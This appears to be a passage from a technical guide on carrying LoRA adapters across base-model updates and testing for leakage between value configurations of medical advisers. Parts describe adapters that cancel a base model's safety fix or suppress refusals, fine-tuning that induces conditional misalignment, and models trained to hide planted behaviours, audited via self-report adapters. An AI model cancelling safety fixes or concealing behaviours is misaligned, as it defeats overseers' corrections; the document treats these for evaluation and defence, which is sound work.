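Distillation also depends on how well the prompts cover the tasks the model handles. In another test, 100 users had each reviewed and rated 450 products for training. With 128 of the reviews as prompts, Heirloom ended 0.9 points below the old accuracy and got 12 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. With all 450, it ended 0.7 points above the old accuracy and got 8 per cent of those answers wrong. So the company should include emergencies, drug interactions and suicide among the prompts, even if most of its real conversations are about colds.

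Medical advice is free text, so Heirloom has to use a cruder method, in which the teacher writes an answer and the student trains on the words. Chen and colleagues tested this on headlines in the style of ten users, scoring each headline by its word overlap with the user's own. On the two Qwen upgrades, the scores were 12.7 and 13.4 before the change, 12.3 and 13.6 after distillation, and 13.1 and 14.6 after retraining on the users' own headlines. Distillation mostly preserved the old behaviour, but retraining scored higher. Word overlap is a weak measure of style, and it would not detect a warning missing from medical advice.

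On a recent phone, moving a film-tagging adapter to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and 20 per cent of the battery, while retraining took about 10 minutes and 5 per cent. Without stored descriptions, the phone has to use several hundred public ones, which takes about two hours and an estimated 60 per cent of the battery. The time and battery use matter little to a company with servers. The old base still has to run when the move begins, which is harder to ensure, so the company should save a copy before the vendor withdraws it.

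Each adviser needs its own predecessor as its teacher, because a single teacher for both would mix their values.

### Reusing the old weights

Some methods try to make the old adapter work on the new base. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, first tested how well an adapter works when it is reused unchanged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then on shop reviews, computer science papers and news, and attached the same old adapter after each stage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, every changed base scored lower with the adapter than the original base did with it, but higher than the same changed base without it. Among the changed bases, the adapter did best on the last one, which had been trained the longest. The amount of further training is therefore a poor guide to whether an old adapter still works.

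ReLoRA builds a starting point for retraining from two parts:

α × (a low-rank version of the base change) + β × (the old adapter's update)

An automatic search tries 20 pairs of α and β on a small validation set to find the best starting point for the adapter. Training keeps the adapter close to that point at first, then lets it move farther away.

Over six tasks, including news classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another, this took 5,437 minutes, compared with 12,628 for training new adapters from scratch. Xu and colleagues also report reaching a target score up to 8.9 times faster, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their totals. It is based on training from scratch taking 255,328 seconds, or about 4,255 minutes, to reach the target on one task, while their total for the whole update on that task is 2,791 minutes. The overall speedup of 2.3 times is the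 safer figure. Most of it comes from reusing the old adapter, since simply copying that adapter and training it further took 6,671 minutes.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that after the Qwen3-4B refresh, accuracy was 1.0 point lower for retraining and 5.1 points lower for distillation when they started from the copied adapter instead of the vendor's. Much of the difference between the studies is probably due to what they compared copying with. The vendor's adapter had already been trained on the task, whereas Xu and colleagues used an empty adapter for comparison. Xu and colleagues also simulated most of their base updates with rank-64 LoRA, which is a much simpler change than a vendor's refresh.

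The search always chose a β between 1.4 and 1.9, which strengthened the old adapter. This is a concern for advisers because strengthening the blunt adapter by 70 per cent might restore its score on referrals but make it more dismissive about everything else. The validation set would need questions on other subjects to reveal this.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, plan for the change when they first train the adapter. Any matrix can be written as W₀ = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and Σ holds the strength of each connection between them. Their adapter changes only the strengths of the r strongest connections. If a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, such an adapter can change the 3 and the 1, but it can't copy one coordinate into the other, as the adapters in the one-layer example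 do. To move to a new base, the method projects the update onto the new base's directions:

UₙUₙᵀ ΔW VₙVₙᵀ

Here ΔW is the old update, and Uₙ and Vₙ come from the new matrix. If that matrix is square and has full rank, its directions span the whole space, so the projection returns ΔW unchanged. The method then amounts to copying the old update, and it depends on its rule of using the adapter only in layers where the two base models have similar directions.

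The main tests involved transferring adapters for drawing styles between versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For one style, the transferred adapter scored 0.332 on a measure of image quality, and an adapter trained directly on the new base scored 0.331. An adapter that only strengthens or weakens what the base has already learned might work for caution, since most assistants have already learned some, but nobody seems to have tried this.

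Mapping adapter weights from one model generation to the next can make the new model perform worse than it does with no adapter. When Chen and colleagues implemented LoRASuite, another published method, for the Phi upgrade, the mapped adapters scored 8.9 per cent on film tags, compared with 26.3 per cent for the new base alone.

### Refusals and safety fixes

These experiments measure how well adapters do their tasks. No one seems to have directly measured what happens to refusals, or to other values held in an adapter, when the base model changes, but related work suggests the risk is real.

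*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) comes closest to testing how a base-model update affects an existing adapter. Guardrail probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect unsafe content. The study kept the probes fixed while updating the model with either general or safety training. For the same amount of training, safety updates raised the probes' false-alarm rate further above its target. The evidence is tentative because one of the two safety datasets overlapped with the test items and the researchers calculated the comparison after they had the scores. An adapter also responds to particular patterns in the activations, so a safety update might disturb the cautious adapter more than a general update would, but this analogy is untested.

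The adapter can also override the new base. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety to adapters, reports that when an adapter is trained on a specialised subject, the combined model stops refusing harmful prompts, even though the base's own safety is intact. *CSULoRA* (2026) also warns that small low-rank updates can substantially alter refusals. A vendor's safety fix to the base may therefore not work under every adapter.

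In the one-layer example, suppose the second output is the tendency to refuse and D is a safety fix that raises it. With no adapter, D changes the output from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5). An adapter with the column (0, 1) and the row (−0.5, 0) subtracts the 0.5 that D adds, so its configuration outputs (1, 2), the same as without the fix, even though the hash of the new base is correct.

Retraining can produce such an adapter if the old training examples contain the behaviour that the fix targets, because an adapter that fits those examples on the new base has to cancel the fix. Distillation carries the same risk, because it trains the adapter to reproduce the old model's behaviour. Before using either method, the company should find the prompts that the fix concerns and give them new answers. It should then test the fix under each adapter, not only on the bare base.

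A developer who changes the base model can't limit testing afterward to answers that look fragile. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible warning signs, including the model's confidence and the gap between its two best options. None of them reliably predicted across updates which individual answers would get worse.

### Apple's adapters for app developers

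Apple let app developers train their own LoRA adapters for its on-device model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matched a particular range of operating system versions, so developers who wanted to support users on different systems had to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version. Apple told them to re-evaluate every adapter for each model version, including for AI safety.

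This policy kept apps from accidentally running an old adapter on a new base, but it also meant that one configuration could exist in several versions at once. If the medical service had been an iPhone app, two users of the cautious adviser might have received advice from different bases and adapters, depending on when they updated their phones.

Apple's last adapter training toolkit, version 26.0.0, doesn't work with OS 27. When a developer asked for a new version in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone replied in June 2026 that Apple was "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." This applies to adapters that developers train, but not necessarily to any that Apple uses for its own features. A developer with two value configurations would have to rebuild both with prompts or move them to another model.

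### Whether to keep, retrain, transfer or distil

The cautious adviser stays exactly as it was only if it stays on the old base. The company could keep it there and move the blunt one to the new base, but this requires memory for a second full model and gives up much of the memory saving that made adapters attractive. The cautious adviser would also miss any safety fixes in the new base. A company that holds its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using the old base for as long as it likes, but a vendor's customer can do so only until the vendor retires it.

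If the company moves both advisers to a new base model, retraining is the natural choice for the blunt one, because its examples still exist and the company wants it to improve. But the old training settings may not suit the new model. When Chen and colleagues retrained film-tagging adapters on the three new generations with the original settings, accuracy ended 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old level, and lower learning rates did better.

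Distillation suits the cautious adviser if the company values continuity more than improvement, or if it no longer has the examples. The company can also combine the two methods by having the old adviser answer everyday questions and the doctors write new answers where the old ones were wrong. Copying the adapter is at best a temporary fix after a refresh, and the company should test the result before offering it to users. With any of these methods, it must also clear the KV cache left by the old base.

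### When the next base learns from one configuration

A base update can also carry one adviser's values to all the others. Suppose the company trains the shared base further on a year of stored conversations, most of them from the blunt adviser. The update D then depends on the blunt adapter's matrices, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and affects every configuration through the term Dx′. Folding the blunt adapter into the base would do this in one step, with D = BᵢAᵢ. Training on its conversations has a similar effect more gradually, but the records show no merge.

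This reaches further than using the blunt adviser to train the cautious adapter, because it affects every configuration on the new base, including ones the company hasn't built yet. If the new base starts from the old one's weights, hidden traits could pass to it along with visible habits, as they can in distillation between adapters. Retraining the cautious adapter on its own examples would restore its caution on the subjects those examples cover, but it might keep some of the base's bluntness on other subjects.

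The company's provenance records therefore also have to cover the base model's training data, so that the company can exclude the blunt adviser's conversations or at least limit their share. If an outside vendor trains the base, the company should ask whether the vendor trains on customers' conversations, because another customer's configuration could affect the cautious adviser in the same way.

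## Testing whether a change stayed in its configuration

Suppose the company has retrained the blunt adviser, and someone has to sign a statement that the cautious adviser is unchanged. That person should first compare files and logits exactly, then compare behaviour, and finally trace the cause of any difference.

### Step one: the exact check

The exact check, which compares hashes and logits as described earlier, can prove the most. If the logits match at every token, sampling more answers to the same prompts adds nothing. The check doesn't cover differences between the test and the live service, such as a full cache or a server that sometimes loads the wrong adapter.

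A vendor's customers can't hash the weights or fix the batches, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a statistical test they can use instead. The tester sends the same prompt many times before and after the change and records the log-probabilities of the candidates for the answer's first token. For each candidate token, the tester averages the "before" values and the "after" values, then takes the mean absolute difference between these averages across all the tokens. Shuffling the "before" and "after" labels many times shows how large a difference arises by chance. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. The test can't show what changed, and it can miss a difference that appears only later in the answer.

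### Step two: a table of behaviour

The behavioural comparison is a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each value measure, such as referrals, missed emergencies or drug warnings. Each cell holds the difference between the scores before and after the change.

The most sensitive test questions are borderline cases on which the two advisers disagree, because a question they answer alike would not reveal requests sent to the wrong adapter. Suppose the cautious adviser refers people with a three-week cough 90 per cent of the time and the blunt one 40 per cent. If the server sends 10 per cent of the cautious adviser's requests to the blunt adapter, the cautious adviser's referral rate falls by 5 points, to 85 per cent.

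The company also needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Jerry Kaplan measured this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, using two small open-weight models and versions of them fine-tuned on good or harmful advice. Every version answered every question twice. On 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, a version's two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at a 5 per cent threshold.

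Scores for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the company should run the old release twice and the new one once, side by side on the same server, instead of relying on last month's scores.

A test that finds no difference may simply be too small. For each measure, the company should decide in advance how large a change it would accept, and pass the measure only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin. (A 90 per cent interval leaves a 5 per cent chance of error on each side.) Suppose the old and new releases of the cautious adviser each answer 300 questions per measure five times, with these results:

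| Measure | Change in points | 90% interval | Accepted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases referred | −0.6 | −2.4 to +1.2 | 3 either way | Pass |
| Emergencies recognised | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | Fall of 1 | Undecided |
| Drug interactions mentioned | −4.0 | −5.8 to −2.2 | 3 either way | Changed, find the cause |

The change in drug warnings is clearly real, though its interval includes values above and below 3 points. The result for emergencies needs to be tested with more questions. Doubling their number would narrow the interval to about 0.6 points either side of the estimate.

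### How many answers are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question. Let dᵢ be the difference between the average scores on question i after and before the change, d̄ the mean of these differences, and n the number of questions. The standard error of d̄ is

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Pairing removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. Averaging the repeated answers to each question first avoids the common mistake of treating five answers to one question as five independent observations.

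Different wordings of one question are related too. Miller handles them by adding up the deviations within each group c before squaring:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

Suppose four deviations are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If each belongs to a separate question, the standard error is √4/4 = 0.5. If the first two are wordings of one question and the last two are wordings of another, it is √8/4, or about 0.71. On one real reading test, Miller found that the grouped standard error was three times the ungrouped one.

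To detect a change of δ 80 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent threshold, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_before/K + σ²_after/K) / δ²

independent questions. K is the number of answers per question, σ² is the variance between answers to the same question, and ω² is the variance of the true change from question to question. If the cautious adviser refers 90 per cent of the time on every question, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For a uniform change of 3 points and five answers per question, n is about 314. With one answer per question it is 1,568. If the true change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, n for five answers rises to about 400.

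Rare failures need a different calculation. If the cautious adviser tells people with chest pain to rest at a rate p, the chance of seeing no such answer in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none appear, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, roughly 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1 per cent after 300 samples with no bad answers, and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If the adviser gets 100,000 such questions a month, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 100 bad answers a month.

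The ordinary standard error of a single rate doesn't work here because it equals zero when there are no failures, as if failure were impossible. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn more generally against error bars based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

The bound also assumes that the 300 samples are independent. If they are ten answers to each of 30 questions, and failure depends almost entirely on the question, there are effectively only 30 observations and the bound is about 10 per cent. A judge that misses failures also raises the bound. The model that Kaplan used to label medical answers recognised only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful. If such a judge flags none of 300 independent answers, the bound on the true rate is about 1.3 per cent, or slightly higher because the 77 per cent is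 itself an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that allows for both the judge's errors and the uncertainty in measuring them.

### Many configurations and many measures

An operator with 100 configurations and 20 measures has 2,000 combinations to test. If nothing has changed, a 5 per cent significance threshold still flags about 100 of them. Testing only the cautious adviser on eight independent measures still gives a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

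The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,000 cells, the threshold becomes 0.000025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent. Detecting the same change in a given cell then takes about 3.3 times as many questions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. The operator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/2,000, and flags the first k cells. If k is 40, for instance, the 40th p-value is at most 0.001, and about two of the 40 flagged cells are likely to be false alarms. The operator can then retest the flagged cells on new questions.

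Both corrections make a real change easier to miss, which is a drawback when someone has to approve a release. The rule based on margins needs no correction, because a release passes only if every measure stays within its margin. A measure that has truly moved too far has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, however many others there are. But an unchanged configuration will sometimes fail on one measure and need a larger test.

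### Tests that miss leakage

An average over many measures can hide a large change in one. In Kaplan's preliminary run, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. That fall was 12 points on new questions written for the main study, which is a reason to confirm the most striking result with new questions. Average accuracy has a similar weakness, which the negative flip rate avoids by counting only answers that changed from right to wrong.

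Comparing configurations with each other can also miss a change. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) checked for leakage between users' personal adapters by measuring how much more alike the adapters' outputs were than the shared parts of the system would explain. The scores were low, at 0.009 and 0.049 for two models. But leakage could change the cautious adviser without making it resemble the blunt one, so the company needs to compare each adviser's answers with its own earlier ones.

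Questions only about colds would miss changes in related habits, which can occur while referrals stay the same. Ordinary questions on other subjects can miss a change too. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip. The test should therefore include questions that mention the trained subject in passing.

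The test also has to use the deployed system prompt. In the same study, GPT-4o models trained on data that was 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time without a system prompt, and 25 per cent of the time with a code template in the system prompt.

If an adviser reasons before it answers, the reasoning setting matters just as much. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful. The same weights gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. An operator who later turns reasoning off to save money would expose users to behaviour that the original test didn't cover.

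Relying on a single model as judge is another weakness. Its biases largely cancel when it scores both releases in the same way, but it can't detect a change that it doesn't classify as important. Neither adviser should be used to judge the other. It helps to add a second judge from another model family, and to have doctors read a sample of answers without knowing which release produced them.

No list of measures covers everything. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a language model to search for differences. It reads about 20 pairs of answers from the old and new models on related prompts and describes a possible difference between the models. A second model then scores answers the first has not seen against that description, without being told which model wrote them, and a statistical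 test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction checks whether the description holds. When the researchers secretly gave one model a persona through its prompt, the method identified it in every run, for all 36 personas. Those differences were deliberate and strong, so the method may still miss a slight loss of caution.

### Step three: finding the route

If the cautious adviser has changed, the company should restore one component of the release at a time and repeat the test on the affected measure. Suppose drug warnings fell by 4 points. The company first puts the old blunt adapter back on the server and clears the cache, changing nothing else. If the warnings return, the effect probably comes through serving, and the company can check whether the cache is responsible by running the new blunt adapter with an empty cache. If they don't return, the company tries the old common prompt, then the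 old base, then the old decoding settings, undoing each switch before the next.

The test should also add new components to the old release one at a time. When components interact, the results can differ from those of restoring old components to the new release. For example, a new sentence in the prompt may affect only an adapter that saw similar wording in training. If both the prompt and the adapter are new, restoring the old version of either one removes the effect, but adding just one of them to the old release doesn't cause it.

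Testing the effect of training data takes a separate experiment, because no one can switch the data off in a finished adapter. If the cautious adviser was trained on pooled conversations, the company should retrain it with and without the suspect examples, keeping the amount of data and the settings the same and using at least two random seeds for each version. If the company compared the new adviser only with the old one, it could mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of the suspect data. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

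### Marker traits as tracers

Small leaks are hard to see when the two advisers mostly agree. To make them easier to see, the company can plant a harmless, unusual habit in a test copy of the blunt adapter and check whether it appears in the other adviser. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted habits for research such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the subject.

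Suppose the marked adapter mentions tidal pools in 80 per cent of its answers and the cautious adviser never does. If the server sends 5 per cent of the cautious adviser's requests to the marked adapter by mistake, about 12 of 300 answers will mention tidal pools. The same fault would lower referrals in the earlier example by only 2.5 points, which a test with 300 questions would often miss. Using a different marker for each configuration would also show where a leak came from.

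The company should run the marked copy through its whole process in a test environment, including caching, merging and the collection of training data. If the marker appears in the cautious adviser, some part of the process can carry traits into it. If the marker doesn't appear, bluntness could still spread to the cautious adviser, because traits differ in how well they survive a merge, a cache transfer or distillation. A reviewer might also delete every odd mention of tidal pools from the training data and leave the blunt advice in. The company should therefore use several markers, including at least one that is a mild preference instead of a fixed phrase.

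Watermarks can trace the data route less visibly. A text watermark slightly favours certain tokens in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that student models trained on watermarked text inherited a detectable bias from all three watermarks it tested. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites an earlier result in which an image watermark was detectable even when only 1 per cent of the training data carried it. Text watermarks act when the model chooses tokens, so they can't trace a faulty merge or a shared cache.

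A mark can also pass through grading. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students that received only numerical scores from a marked evaluator acquired its mark, which showed in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems. If the blunt adviser scores the cautious one's practice answers, the company could test for influence by marking the blunt adviser and checking the cautious one for the mark, without either model sharing any text.

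### What a model can report about itself

Asking the cautious adviser whether it has changed is not a reliable test, because its answer comes from the same weights as its behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried to improve such self-reports. They fine-tuned many versions of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a single extra LoRA adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour. An operator with many configurations on one base model could train such an adapter once and use it on all of them.

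An automated investigator using this adapter was tested on 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had been trained not to admit. With ten guesses per model, it found the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. On models without any of the planted behaviours, the adapter often falsely reported one from its training set. The adapter also revealed 16 of 52 habits in a model trained to seek high ratings from a scoring system, but never the goal that connected them.

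In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a new reporting adapter for each model on that model's own training data. Across eight fine-tuned models, 29 per cent of the new adapters' reports described a behaviour that wasn't there, compared with 59 per cent for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. The new adapters found the right behaviour on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier one. But a prompt counted as a success if any of five answers was right. If each answer independently had a 20 per cent chance of being right, 67 per cent of prompts would count as successes. An auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour also can't tell which of the five answers to believe.

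Self-reports are therefore useful for suggesting what to test. After retraining the cautious adviser on data of uncertain origin, the company could use them and investigate claims that appear only for the new version. But they can't show that nothing changed. They are also poorly suited to finding a wrong adapter ID or a stale cache, because the reporting adapter alters the system the company wants to inspect.

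### Who has to be retested

The table lists the tests to run after each event. A full test includes the whole row of value measures, taken under the deployed prompt and settings.

| Event | Full test | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter retrained | Configurations that use it, merges rebuilt from it, and configurations that read its output | All others |
| Prompt edited | Every configuration that uses the prompt | All others |
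| Cache policy changed | Every configuration that can now read entries written with other weights | All others on the server, with the cache full and empty |
| Adapters merged | The merged configuration, or every configuration if the merge changed the shared base | The original configurations, if the base is intact |
| Data pooled | Every configuration later trained on the pool, directly or through another model | Configurations not trained on it |
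| Base updated or quantized | Every configuration | None can pass |

After retraining the blunt adapter, the company should run a full test on the blunt adviser and an exact check on the cautious adviser. It should also send a smaller set of borderline questions and emergencies through the cautious adviser's live service, because the exact check can't detect a routing fault there. If both tests pass, the signatory can state that the cautious adviser's files and test logits are unchanged, that referrals on 300 borderline questions changed by less than 3 points, and that 3,000 independent emergency questions produced no dangerous answer. If the company later trains the cautious adviser on pooled conversations, that statement no longer applies and the cautious adviser needs a full test.
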